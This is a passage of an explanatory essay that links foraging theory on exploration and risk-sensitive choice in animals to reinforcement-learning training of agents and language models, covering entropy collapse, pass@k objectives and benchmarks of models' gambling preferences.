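In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt is scored relative to the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the group produces no signal. With eight attempts per problem, all of them fail 92% of the time if the model's success rate is 1%, and 43% of the time if it is 10%. DAPO, a training recipe that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, discards groups with no signal and draws new problems until the batch is full. In their tests on a 2024 mathematics competition, adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter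 model's score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the recipe. The step makes training more efficient, but it doesn't help the model find a first solution to problems it can't solve.

Once a model starts to succeed, training creates a second problem by reducing the variety of its attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts, by an equally correct method B in 5%, and fails in the other 65%. Both methods earn the same reward, but the model samples A six times as often, so A receives more of the reinforcement. If training follows the average update of the simplest policy-gradient method, with all failures treated as one option, then by the time the success rate reaches 99%, B's share has fallen to 1.4% and the model uses A about 68 times as often. On a harder problem where only B works, the model may now rarely try it.

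Researchers measure this variety as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and zero when it puts all of it on one. Ganqu Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that, without countermeasures, models' scores rose as their entropy fell, along a predictable curve. In their main runs, about three quarters of each change happened in the first twelfth of training. The models had largely gained accuracy by losing variety, and they improved little once it was gone. Yang Yue and colleagues reported a related pattern the same year. Models trained on pass-or-fail rewards solved more problems on the first attempt than the models they started from, but with hundreds of attempts per problem, the starting models often solved more.

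One countermeasure is to loosen the limit on how far a single update can raise a word's probability. The usual limit is a factor of 1.2, so a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% can reach 100%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28, which lets rare words gain more, and this added about two percentage points on the same competition. Cui's group instead restrained the small share of words whose updates reduced entropy most. Averaged over several tests, this gave gains of about 2 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6 for one with 32 billion.

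These methods preserve variety, which makes training less likely to eliminate method B, but uncertainty about whether B would work doesn't make the model more likely to try it. Some other methods reward a whole group of attempts for its best member, which also changes how much the model favors or avoids approaches with variable outcomes.

### What remains in the finished policy

Exploration has a very long horizon during training because a trick the agent discovers in one episode can raise its reward in every later episode. The trainer therefore has good reason to accept many failures for one discovery. But the policy is usually credited only with the reward from the current episode, so a failed excursion lowers that episode's score even if it produces information that is useful later. Trainers add randomness and bonuses partly because ordinary reward doesn't reinforce exploration that helps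 only later episodes.

Added randomness has the least lasting effect on an agent's behaviour. Dabney and colleagues designed their method to leave the agent's preferred policy unmodified, and Q-learning estimates the value of acting without the random steps, so the exploration disappears when the designer switches them off. Some other algorithms do account for their own random steps, and agents trained with them usually learn caution. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random learns to walk farther from a cliff edge. That habit can persist after the random steps stop, but it is hardly a preference for exploration.

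An exploration bonus could leave more exploratory behavior after training, because it trains the preferred policy itself. The finished agent no longer receives the bonus, but it may still tend to enter rooms that look unfamiliar if that tendency was strong when training ended. This is probably more likely if the environment kept changing and the bonus stayed high, since the habit would have been reinforced to the end. If the bonus had faded before the last part of training, task reward would have had time to remove detours that brought no benefit.

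The third route needs neither. In the earlier example, the familiar patch yields 0.6 a day and the untried patch yields either 1 or 0. If each training episode lasts two days and redraws the quality of the untried patch, a policy with memory can try that patch on the first day and go back if it is empty. This yields an average of 1.3 per episode, against 1.2 for staying, so the agent learns to explore from ordinary reward. With one-day episodes, it would learn never to try the new patch. If the new patch were good in every episode, the agent would learn to go there without exploring. Learned exploration therefore requires uncertainty that is renewed each episode, a memory of what has happened so far, and enough time to use what the agent finds.

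Language models working on varied tasks with tools meet these conditions well. A coding model can read a file or run a test before it commits to a change, and the next task will involve a different program. When the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, and γ is 1, exploring forgoes no reward along the way, though it uses up part of any limit on steps or text. A forager in a half-empty bush, by contrast, has to give up berries to look elsewhere. If a model has two candidate fixes and no idea which is right, guessing passes half the time, while one informative test could make success almost certain. This suggests that pass-or-fail training should encourage a good deal of checking within an attempt, although this argument rests on the structure of the reward, not on an experiment that isolates its effect.

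One way to distinguish these origins is to freeze a policy, switch off added noise, give it unfamiliar options, and tell it how many choices remain. An agent that has learned the value of information should explore less when few choices remain, as participants in Maggie's Farm did in short games. If the exploration is a leftover habit of visiting new places, it would not change with the number of choices left.

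An agent that has learned to explore only because exploration increases its reward should stop when exploration no longer does. Kilpatrick and El Hady's analysis of patches that refill gives an extreme case. If patches recover fast enough, a forager that maximises intake stops exploring as soon as it finds one rich patch, because a known rich patch has refilled by the time it would leave for an unknown one. With ten patches, four of them rich, it would visit on average only 22% of the ten. Random variation in the length of its visits makes it explore somewhat more, but only a forager that values information for its own sake goes on to visit all ten.

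## When a forager should gamble

Trying an unfamiliar patch can be worth a poor first meal if the forager learns something it can use later. But a forager may also have good reason to gamble when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose a small bird knows that one patch always gives three seeds and another gives either none or six, with equal odds. Both patches average three seeds, but on a winter evening the bird may still have good reason to choose the gamble, because three seeds may not be enough to keep it alive until morning.

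### When twice the food is not worth twice as much

The spread of possible rewards matters only if the value of food is not proportional to its amount. If each extra seed adds less value for a bird than the one before, a graph of value against number of seeds bends over like the top of a hill. The midpoint of a straight line between the points for no seeds and six seeds is the average value of a gamble with equal odds of either. The curve is above the line there, so three certain seeds are worth more than the gamble.

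Suppose a forager can eat three seeds for certain or take an even chance of six seeds or none. If the value of a meal is 0 for no seeds, 8 for three and 10 for six, the certain meal is worth 8 and the gamble is worth 5 on average. If three seeds are worth only 2, because most of the benefit comes with the last few, the gamble is still worth 5 and is now the better choice. Both cases are examples of Jensen's inequality. Diminishing returns make a forager variance-averse, and increasing returns make it variance-prone.

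A variance-averse forager would even accept a lower average intake to avoid the gamble. Houston and Rosenström compare this to buying insurance, which costs more on average than it pays out. The theory still needs to explain which way the line bends for a real animal and under what conditions.

### Ten units by dusk

In 1981 David Stephens modeled a small bird that can't feed at night. It survives if its energy reserves at dusk exceed some requirement *R* and starves otherwise. Reserves beyond *R* bring no further benefit, so the value of its reserves is a step function with the jump at *R*.

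The bird's reserves at dusk are the sum of many small gains, so they roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. The distance from the mean to the requirement, measured in standard deviations, is

z = (R − m) / s

and the bird's chance of survival is the share of the bell curve that lies above *z*. The lower *z* is, the better the bird's chances. To see the effect of more variance with the mean held fixed, differentiate with respect to *s*:

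dz/ds = (m − R) / s²

If the mean is above the requirement, this is positive, so more variance raises *z* and makes death more likely. If the mean is below the requirement, more variance lowers *z* and makes death less likely. The energy budget rule therefore says that a forager should be variance-prone if it expects to fall short of its needs and variance-averse if it expects to meet them.

The table gives the chance of survival when the bird needs 10 units.

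| Average reserves at dusk | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 31% |
| 12 | 98% | 69% |

Under the same formula, an option with a lower average can give a better chance of survival. A bird that would average 8 units with a standard deviation of 1 survives 2% of the time, but 16% of the time if it switches to an option with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. When both averages are above the threshold, a steady option averaging 12 can be safer than a variable one averaging 16 (98% against 93%). Choosing the option with the lower average is therefore not always a mistake for a forager that has a threshold to reach.

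The bird that gambles is not courting danger. It accepts more outcome variance because this lowers its chance of dying.

### How much the choice matters

Stephens's rule predicts whether a forager should choose the variable or the constant option, but not how much the choice matters. Lim and colleagues measure how much it matters by the difference in survival between a variable option and a constant one with the same mean. In the example, the variable option has a standard deviation of 4.

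| Average reserves at dusk | Survival with the constant option | Survival with the variable option | Effect of gambling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2% | +2 |
| 6 | 0% | 16% | +16 |
| 9 | 0% | 40% | +40 |
| 11 | 100% | 60% | −40 |
| 14 | 100% | 84% | −16 |
| 18 | 100% | 98% | −2 |

A bird that averages 18 units will almost certainly survive whatever it does, and one that averages 2 will almost certainly die, so natural selection would hardly act on the preferences of either. Under this "gradual" version of the rule, neither indifference nor a preference opposite to the predicted one is evidence against the theory when a bird is far from the threshold, because some other pressure could easily outweigh so small an effect.

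This is a reasonable point about selection, but it makes the rule harder to test. To count a result against the rule, an experimenter would have to know how much survival was at stake, which few experiments measure. The table also shows that the effect is largest just beside the threshold, where it changes sign, so a small error in estimating the requirement can reverse the prediction. An experimenter who puts the requirement at 10 units when it is really 8 will expect a bird averaging 9 to gamble, when gambling is nearly the worst thing it could do. More careful measurement would only partly solve this problem.

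### More choices and more thresholds

In Stephens's derivation, the bird picks one option and uses it all day. Real foragers choose repeatedly and can react to their luck. The rule still holds for repeated choices if the bird reapplies it each time, using its current reserves and the time left.

Suppose a bird needs 12 seeds to survive the night and has three choices left before dusk, each between three certain seeds and an even chance of six or none. Three safe choices give it only 9, so it would starve. Gambling all three times gives it a 50% chance of survival. That chance rises to 62.5% if it gambles first and then adjusts to the result. If it wins, two safe choices bring it to exactly 12. If it loses, it must gamble twice more and win both times.

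So the bird should choose the safe option after a win and keep gambling after a loss. Houston and Rosenström point out that animals often do the opposite. Rats that have just received the good outcome from a variable option are very likely to choose it again, and monkeys and people often leave a variable option after a bad outcome. Under the energy budget rule, a loss is never a reason to leave the variable option, because it only puts the forager further behind.

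This "win–stay, lose–shift" pattern makes sense if luck comes in runs. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, simulated animals that used one unit of energy per step and died if their reserves reached zero. The environment was either good or sparse and switched only occasionally. In one version, a safe action gave the same average return in both conditions, while a risky action gave more in good times and less in sparse times but had the same overall average as the safe one. An animal that took the safe action whenever it could survived a winter of 500 steps about 70% of the time. One that repeated the risky action after a large reward and dropped it after getting nothing survived about 74% of the time. In this simulation the last reward helped predict the next one, whereas in the rule's derivation past outcomes affect only how much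 the bird still needs.

The simulation results also depend heavily on details such as how much the safe action yields. When it yielded more, always choosing it gave a survival rate of almost 91%, as high as that of an animal that could see the true state of the environment.

The rule's predictions can also reverse if a bird can starve during the day, because a run of bad luck in the morning may kill it before it can recover. Lim and colleagues describe a model in which such a bird should be variance-averse when its reserves are dangerously low and plenty of daylight is left, even though it expects to fall short by dusk. Nearer dusk, the overnight requirement matters more and the original rule applies again.

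A second threshold can make a well-fed animal gamble. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food to survive and 16 to breed as well. Following an illustration by Houston and Rosenström, let survival alone be worth 5 and survival with breeding 7. The bird can choose among three options that all average 14 units.

| Possible reserves (equal odds) | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always 14 | 5 |
| 12 or 16 | 6 |
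| 8 or 20 | 3.5 |

The moderate gamble is the best of the three options because it offers the bird a chance to breed without putting its survival in doubt. The largest gamble is the worst. The single-threshold rule favors the constant option because the bird expects to survive. Hurly and Oseen found in 1999 that rufous hummingbirds preferred an option with intermediate variance, and Hurly later explained the result with a two-threshold model of this kind. A steady chance of dying from other causes, such as predators, strengthens the case for gambling on reproduction, because the animal may not get another opportunity.

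With these additions, the theory can predict gambling or caution on either side of the survival threshold. This makes it more realistic, but it predicts less unless the researcher knows the thresholds beforehand. Houston and Rosenström suggest that a preference for intermediate variance, or two switches in preference as conditions improve, would favour the two-threshold model over the simple rule.

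### What animals choose

The first evidence came in 1980, a year before Stephens published his theory. Thomas Caraco and two colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, choose between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. The birds preferred the constant option when they could expect to get enough energy for the day and the variable option when they could not.

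*Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes a particularly clear later test with the same species. Caraco's group offered the birds a choice between three seeds for certain and an even chance of six or none, and changed only the temperature. At 19°C, an average of three seeds per choice was enough to maintain the birds' weight, and they preferred the certain option. At 1°C it was not enough, and they preferred the gamble. The change in preference must therefore have depended on the birds' need or on some other effect of the cold.

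Reviews of the wider literature have been much less favourable. *Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) tabulated 59 studies covering 28 species of insects, fish, birds and mammals. Most found some sensitivity to variance, but the clearest pattern depended on what varied, not on how hungry the animals were. Animals were mostly variance-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied, and almost always variance-prone when the delay before food varied.

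The energy budget rule doesn't obviously explain this difference. Bateson suggests that animals may judge an option by its short-term rate, calculated for each meal and then averaged. In Bateson and Kacelnik (1995), *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources*, starlings could get five units of food after a fixed 20 seconds, or after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds with equal probability. Counting only these delays, the fixed option gives 0.25 units a second. The variable option gives 2 units a second on the short waits and 0.08 on the long ones, an average of about 1.04. The birds preferred the variable option, although its average wait was 31.5 seconds. Discounting would favour the same choice, because a very quick meal gains more value than a very late one loses.

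Animals may therefore prefer variable delays because these sometimes bring food quickly, regardless of the risk of starvation. Stephens himself came to see animals' responses to variance and their preference for immediate food as signs that the traditional models were incomplete, because they ignored the timing of meals.

The energy budget rule's central claim is that preference switches when the budget changes from positive to negative. To test it, researchers have to vary the budget, which many of the 59 studies did not do. In 2013 Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed 35 studies that did vary it, and only 10 of them found the predicted switch.

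This is a poor result for a rule that makes such a clear prediction, but there are two reasons not to treat every failure as a refutation. Lim and colleagues note that the negative results tend to come from larger species, which can survive a bad day more easily than a junco can. Houston and Rosenström add that the "predicted" switch is the one the experimenters expected, and their expectations may not match the conditions in which the species evolved. For example, a laboratory rat that has never starved may not be on a negative budget in any sense that matters to it, even if it ate very little that morning.

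The main rival explanation fits the same data no better. It holds that animals avoid variable amounts because of how they perceive and remember quantities, so they should avoid variance whatever their energy budget. Lim and colleagues count only 8 of the 35 studies as consistently finding this aversion. Houston and Rosenström also list 15 studies in which animals, including pigeons, rats, monkeys, apes and people, preferred a gamble between equally likely amounts to a fixed amount equal to its average.

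The same species can also change its preference for reasons that have little to do with need. Rhesus macaques often gamble in laboratory tasks but were variance-averse when foraging in a large enclosure. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent when a single cup might or might not hide food, but variance-prone when the food was always under one of several cups, even though the odds were the same. Houston and Rosenström conclude that no simple general theory of evolutionary advantage or psychological mechanism accounts for the evidence.

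### Ants and lizards

Recent experiments show how hard it is to test the rule fairly. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021), individual black garden ants learned to associate one scent with a constant sugar solution and another with a solution that was sometimes weak and sometimes strong. When both had the same average concentration, 58 of 64 ants chose the constant one. When the researchers made the strong solution stronger, so that the variable option's average concentration was about 45% higher than the constant one's, 48 of 64 ants still chose the constant one.

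Choosing a lower average can be rational for a forager with a threshold to meet, because it may gain by giving up some food for reliability. This reasoning applies less well to an ant, whose load goes into a common store. If a hundred workers each independently brought back a weak or strong load, their luck would nearly cancel out, and the colony would almost certainly do better with the variable feeder. Earlier work on whole colonies of the same species had found no overall preference between constant and variable feeders with almost the same average.

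De Agrò and colleagues instead suggest that perception explains the ants' variance-aversion. If ants sense concentration on a roughly logarithmic scale, the difference between weak and medium feels larger than an equal difference between medium and strong. Consistent with this, ants split about evenly between the feeders when the medium solution was three times as strong as the weak one and the strong solution was three times as strong as the medium. However, they showed no clear preference when this account predicted a slight preference for the variable feeder, which may mean that very strong solutions all taste alike to them. The experiments show that variance-aversion can have a cause unrelated to need, but they don't test the predicted switch because they did not vary the ants' energy budget.

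In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) tested whether hunger makes lizards more likely to gamble, and found that it does. They trained wild-caught rock agamas from southern India to choose between a constant dish, which held two mealworms, and a variable dish, which held either none or four. One group chose every day. The other chose only every third day, with no food in between. On average, the well-fed lizards chose the constant dish 9.9 times and the variable dish 7.3 times, while the starved lizards chose the constant dish 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times.

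Both preferences were in the predicted direction but mild. The well-fed lizards chose the constant dish about 58% of the time and the starved ones about 43%, whereas a lizard that followed the rule exactly would choose one dish every time. Banerjee and Thaker did not measure how much energy the lizards needed, and the two groups' changes in body mass did not differ significantly, so the starved lizards, though hungrier, may not have been on course to starve.

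Some choices that look like gambles show no clear sign of more variable payoffs. Small young bluehead wrasse, a Caribbean reef fish, are more likely than larger ones to live alone, although fish in groups survive better. Bogdan, Dingeldein and colleagues suspected that solitary fish had more variable feeding success and were gambling on fast growth. In *Risk-sensitive foraging does not explain condition-dependent choices in settling reef fish larvae* (2020), they examined the stomach contents and growth of 230 fish and found no significant difference between solitary and grouped fish in the average or variability of either measure. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference, but the study found no evidence that these fish gamble.

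### Rats in variable patches

In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025) added variance to the kind of environment that the marginal value theorem describes. Four rats moved between two arenas, or patches, where sugar pellets arrived more slowly the longer a rat stayed. In a standard patch, pellets came one at a time. In a variable patch, the researchers cancelled half of the deliveries at random and doubled the rest, so the average yield was the same. Between patches, rats had to wait in a corridor for either 5 or 30 seconds.

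Over 578 patch visits, the rats stayed longer when the wait was longer, as the theorem predicts. They spent less time in variable patches than in standard ones when the wait was short, but not when it was long. The long wait also made the environment poorer, since the rats earned about 61 pellets per session instead of 70, so their aversion to variance disappeared in poorer conditions.

Garcia and Wikenheiser interpret this result inconsistently in their discussion. They first note that, under the energy budget rule, foragers should tolerate variance in a lean environment, which fits their result, but they then describe the same result as contrary to the rule. The first description is correct about the direction of the change, although the rats only became indifferent and never preferred the variable patches.

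The agreement is weak support in any case. The researchers gave the rats extra food each day, adjusted to what they had earned, to keep their weight steady. A poor session therefore left a rat with little or no shortfall by the end of the day, so the rule does not predict a change in its preference. The variable patches also varied in both the timing and the amount of food, and animals tend to respond to these two kinds of variability in opposite ways. With only four rats, one unusual animal could also affect the result considerably.

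A simpler possibility, which the paper doesn't consider, is that a rat leaves a patch after a certain time without food. Deliveries in the variable patches were on average twice as far apart, so the rat would leave those patches sooner even if it were indifferent to variance. A longer wait in the corridor might make it more patient in every patch and so hide the difference. Testing this would require comparing how long the rats had gone without food when they left each kind of patch.

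The experiment is more informative about overstaying. The best stay was 89 seconds with the short wait and 147 seconds with the long one, and on average the rats stayed longer than that in both cases. If they had stayed to reduce their uncertainty about a patch, they should have stayed longest in the variable patches, whose yield is harder to learn, but they didn't. Their visits also grew longer over a session, when they should have been becoming more certain. Uncertainty therefore doesn't explain these rats' overstaying well, though it may still explain overstaying in other tasks, where visits have usually become shorter with experience.

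### A sound rule with a poor record

Despite this evidence, the energy budget rule still gives the mathematically best choice for a forager that knows the odds, has one threshold to reach by a fixed time and gains nothing from any surplus. The failed predictions call into question whether animals are in that position and, if so, whether they follow the rule. A laboratory animal usually has to learn the odds from experience, which can itself make it avoid variable options, and the experimenter will not normally let it starve.

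The rule also doesn't support the looser idea that species from harsh or unpredictable places should like to gamble. Houston and Rosenström show that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from unpredictability in the wild. Some argued that chimpanzees should be more variance-prone than bonobos because their food in the wild is less certain, while others argued that lemurs should be variance-averse because Madagascar is so unpredictable. In each case the animals' choices agreed with the researchers' argument. An unpredictable environment could just as well favour ways of coping with variability, such as using less energy or hoarding food.

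Whether a forager should gamble depends on whether it expects to meet its needs by the deadline, not on how far it is from meeting them now. A bird with low reserves at dawn should play safe if it is beside a rich bush, because it can expect to eat enough by dusk.

Some of the better evidence for the rule comes from people, perhaps because experimenters can tell them the odds and the target. Nils Kolling and colleagues gave participants blocks of eight choices and let them keep their winnings from a block only if they reached a set total. Participants gambled more as the amount they still needed per remaining choice increased. Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024) set no target in *Foraging in a non-foraging task*. Participants chose between 10 certain points and a gamble with stated odds, and they accepted the same gambles more often when most of the other gambles on offer were poor.

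Mochizuki and colleagues interpret this as the sensitivity to need that foraging theory predicts. But these participants had no total to reach, so they could not fall short. They may have applied a habit that is useful in life to a task where it had no use, or a 50% chance may have looked better to them compared with a run of 40% chances. Kolling's task matches the theory more closely because it uses a threshold reward, which pays only if a total reaches a set level. A machine agent trained on such a reward has the same incentive to gamble when it is behind.

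## Whether trained agents gamble

Training an agent to maximise expected total reward favours neither high nor low variance in outcomes, unless something like a threshold makes variance matter. Mochizuki and colleagues simulated people who each made 60 choices between a sure payoff and a gamble. Ignoring variance earned the most points on average in both rich and poor environments. When the goal was instead to reach a minimum, set between 850 and 1,150 points, the best strategy shifted towards gambling as the minimum rose or the environment got poorer.

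If a risk-neutral agent prefers one of two options with equal mean rewards, the preference must come from something other than the means, such as the human text it learned from. The agent also takes any gamble with even a slightly higher mean, so it would give up a certain 5 points for an even chance of 0 or 10.1. Many people would call that gambling, although the agent attaches no value to the variance.

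### Rewards that depend on a total

Suppose a trading agent with one trade left earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the episode with at least 100 coins, and 0 otherwise. A safe trade adds 5 coins, and a risky one either adds 20 or loses 10 with equal odds, so both add 5 on average. With 96 coins, the agent should take the safe trade, which guarantees the reward. With 90 coins, the safe trade leaves it short at 95, while the risky trade gives it a 50% chance of the reward. Even a trade with a 10% chance of adding 10 coins and a 90% chance of losing everything would be better than the safe one. At 90 coins, the agent is therefore variance-prone about coins, although it is still risk-neutral about reward.

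A small bird at dusk faces this problem. A task has the same form if the agent builds up or uses up some quantity, can tell how far it is from the required level, and can choose between steadier and more variable ways of continuing. A program rewarded for winning a game by any margin should protect a lead and complicate the position when behind. A coding model that passes if its program runs within a set time should try a drastic rewrite only when small improvements would not be enough.

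Finding a single goal in a maze differs from the bird's problem because the agent has no total to build up. A step limit makes the two more alike, since the agent can then run out of time. With 10 steps left, a route that is equally likely to take 5 or 19 steps is better than one that always takes 12, though both average 12. Tasks that require every part to be correct are also a poor match for the bird's problem. A surplus in one part can't make up for a failure in another, so the agent should make each part as reliable as it can.

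An agent that has to stop when its resources run out can also face a threshold, even if its reward has none. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents whose rewards and losses also change a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and does not pay any loss beyond what it had. In one example, a player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal odds. The table shows the player's average final money after each first choice, assuming the best choices afterwards.

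| Rounds to play | Silver first | Gold first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11 | $10 |

The golden coin is worth nothing on average, but a player with $1 can lose only that dollar. This limit on losses makes gambling worthwhile in a short game. In a long game, a player who goes broke misses many later rounds, so the silver coin is better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent with a low budget gambles when little time is left and is cautious when much is left, while an agent with a large enough budget is risk-neutral. Birds that can starve during the day should behave similarly, but here the pattern comes from an agent that only maximises total reward.

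### Discounting and uncertain delays

Discounting makes an agent prefer variable delays, as animals usually do. Suppose one option gives 1 point after exactly 10 steps, and another gives 1 point after either 1 step or 19, with equal odds. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The second is worth the average of 0.9 and 0.9¹⁹, which is 0.52.

An agent that maximises its long-run rate is indifferent, since both options give one point every 10 steps on average. For the agent with γ at 0.9, the variable wait is as good as a fixed wait of about 6 steps. With γ at 0.99, it is as good as a fixed wait of 9.6 steps, so the preference for the variable wait almost disappears. With γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the preference disappears completely. A penalty proportional to length does not restore it, because the average penalty depends only on the average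 number of steps.

A discounting agent could therefore reproduce one of the most consistent findings about foragers without an energy budget. Nobody appears to have published a test that gives trained agents this choice at several discount factors.

### Options that disappoint early

Learning can make an agent avoid variable options even when its objective is risk-neutral. Suppose an agent knows that one option always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 0 or 2 with equal odds, and the agent can learn about it only by choosing it. The agent keeps choosing the variable option as long as its rewards have averaged at least 1, then switches permanently to the safe option. Half of these agents get nothing on their first try and never return. About 75% have given up within ten tries and 92% within a hundred, although both options have the same average reward.

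Bad luck with an option has a lasting effect because it stops the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct its bad impression. An agent that starts with good luck keeps choosing the option and soon finds out that it isn't as good as it seemed. Jerker Denrell and James March described this asymmetry in 2001, and researchers call it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias also arises when a bad impression only makes the agent choose an option less often, which is closer to what happens in most training.

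In 2002 Yael Niv and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated bumblebees. They used artificial evolution to produce learning rules for bees that collected nectar. The bees preferred flowers with a constant yield to variable flowers with the same average, even though twice the nectar was worth exactly twice as much to them. They did so even when they had evolved in a world without variable flowers, so the aversion must have been a side effect of learning quickly from recent rewards.

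Such an agent's choices come from a mistaken estimate of an average, not from an aversion to variance itself, and would probably change if the estimate were correct. The random actions that designers add during training should also weaken the effect, because they make the agent retry options it has stopped choosing.

The effect may help explain a common complaint about language models that search for new solutions to open problems. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) says that the usual training objective "penalizes variance" and that models settle on a narrow set of low-risk changes. But that objective is expected reward, which does not penalize variance. A likelier cause is the learning process, which makes approaches that have already scored well more common and gives the model fewer chances to find out whether the others were merely unlucky.

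### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some trainers want a model to have one success among several attempts, and this does create a preference for spread. Suppose the trainer scores a group of four attempts by its best member. A method that always scores 0.5 earns 0.5. A method with an even chance of 0 or 1 earns 1 unless all four attempts fail, so it earns 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 0.94, on average. For pass-or-fail tasks, researchers call this measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

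pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With graded scores the equivalent is max@k, the expected best score of *k* attempts.

*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is an early example of training directly on pass@k. The simplest method gives every attempt the score of its whole group, so a failed attempt gets as much credit as a successful one in the same group. *RSPO* (2025), which describes its approach as risk-seeking, warns that this makes training inefficient.

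*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) uses a toy problem to show what these objectives favour. The agent aims at a point on a line, and its attempts land around that point with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attempt that lands at *x* scores *x*² if *x* is between 0 and 1, and nothing if *x* is above 1. An agent judged on single attempts should aim at about 0.86, and roughly 8% of its attempts will land past 1. By the same calculation, an agent judged on the best of eight attempts should aim at about 0.97 and let about 37% land past 1, because it needs only one attempt to land just below 1.

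Another method uses an explicit measure of how much the trainer values variance. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replaced the average reward with

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

where *r* is the reward, E means the average over attempts, and β sets the attitude to variance. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A positive β favours spread and a negative one penalises it. An even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.72 at β = 2 and 0.91 at β = 8, while a certain 0.5 is worth 0.5 at any β.

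Both groups tested their methods on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in many attempts (16 for Walder and Karkhanis, 32 for Jiang and colleagues), after ordinary training and after training that favours spread.

| Model | One attempt: ordinary | One attempt: favouring spread | Many attempts: ordinary | Many attempts: favouring spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
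| Gemma 2, 9B (Walder and Karkhanis) | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (Walder and Karkhanis) | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B (Jiang and colleagues) | 21.4 | 21.3 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B (Jiang and colleagues) | 26.6 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 48.3 |

The models gained three to six percentage points when they had many attempts. With one attempt, both of Walder and Karkhanis's models did somewhat worse, while Jiang's did about as well or better. In Jiang's analysis of the 7-billion-parameter model, 8% of problems went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved because the model's answers varied more.

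Walder and Karkhanis's method did worse than ordinary training when Jiang's group tried it on the smallest model, solving 36.6% of problems in 32 attempts. They attribute this to the model's answers becoming less varied, because the method never directly lowers the probability of a failed attempt. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a correction that makes the upward and downward adjustments average zero.

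These results don't show that the models learned to prefer gambles. On any single problem, raising the chance of success per attempt also raises pass@k. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that improving pass@k can conflict with improving single-attempt success only across problems. Suppose method A always solves 60% of problems, method B always solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which kind of problem it has. For a single attempt, it should always use A and solve 60%. For four attempts, it should use A about 53% of the time, which raises pass@4 from 60% to 94% but lowers its success on one attempt to 51%. The model has learned to vary its approach, and each attempt may be as careful as before.

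Jiang and colleagues demonstrated their "risk-seeking" method on a simulated agent choosing among 100 options with fixed rewards. The agent started at an option worth 0.6, and a distant option was worth 1. With ordinary training it stayed at 0.6, while with β at 4 or above it found the better option. Because the rewards were fixed, the variance that helped was in the agent's own choices, so the method is better described as a way to explore.

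Favouring high scores does not always produce variety. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) used a similar exponential objective to train a model on a single open problem, where only the best solution matters. *CURIO* (2026) tested this method on two mathematical problems and found that it produced less diverse programs, at every stage shown, than a version with an added exploration bonus. If one construction already scores well, strongly favouring the highest scores can concentrate the model's attempts around it.

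### What language models choose

The most thorough measurements come from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They had nine language models choose between a gamble, with even odds of a larger or smaller payoff, and a guaranteed amount in between, and found the guaranteed amount at which each model switched. In the simplest version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral chooser switches between 9 and 10 tokens, so the researchers would score it at about 9.5.

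Most of the recent models were close to neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.5 whether the tokens were for itself, a person or another AI. Claude Opus 5 scored 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a person, and Kimi K3 scored 9.6 and 7.8, so both were more cautious when the tokens were for a person. In a separate series of OpenAI models, the score rose from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.5 for GPT-5.6.

This trend is consistent with more training on expected reward making models risk-neutral, but the benchmark is only weak evidence for that cause because the tokens were hypothetical and the models weren't trained to collect them. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. Most older models could also do the calculation, but details of the scenario more often led them to choose differently. The trend may therefore reflect how models approach numerical puzzles more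 than a general attitude to variance.

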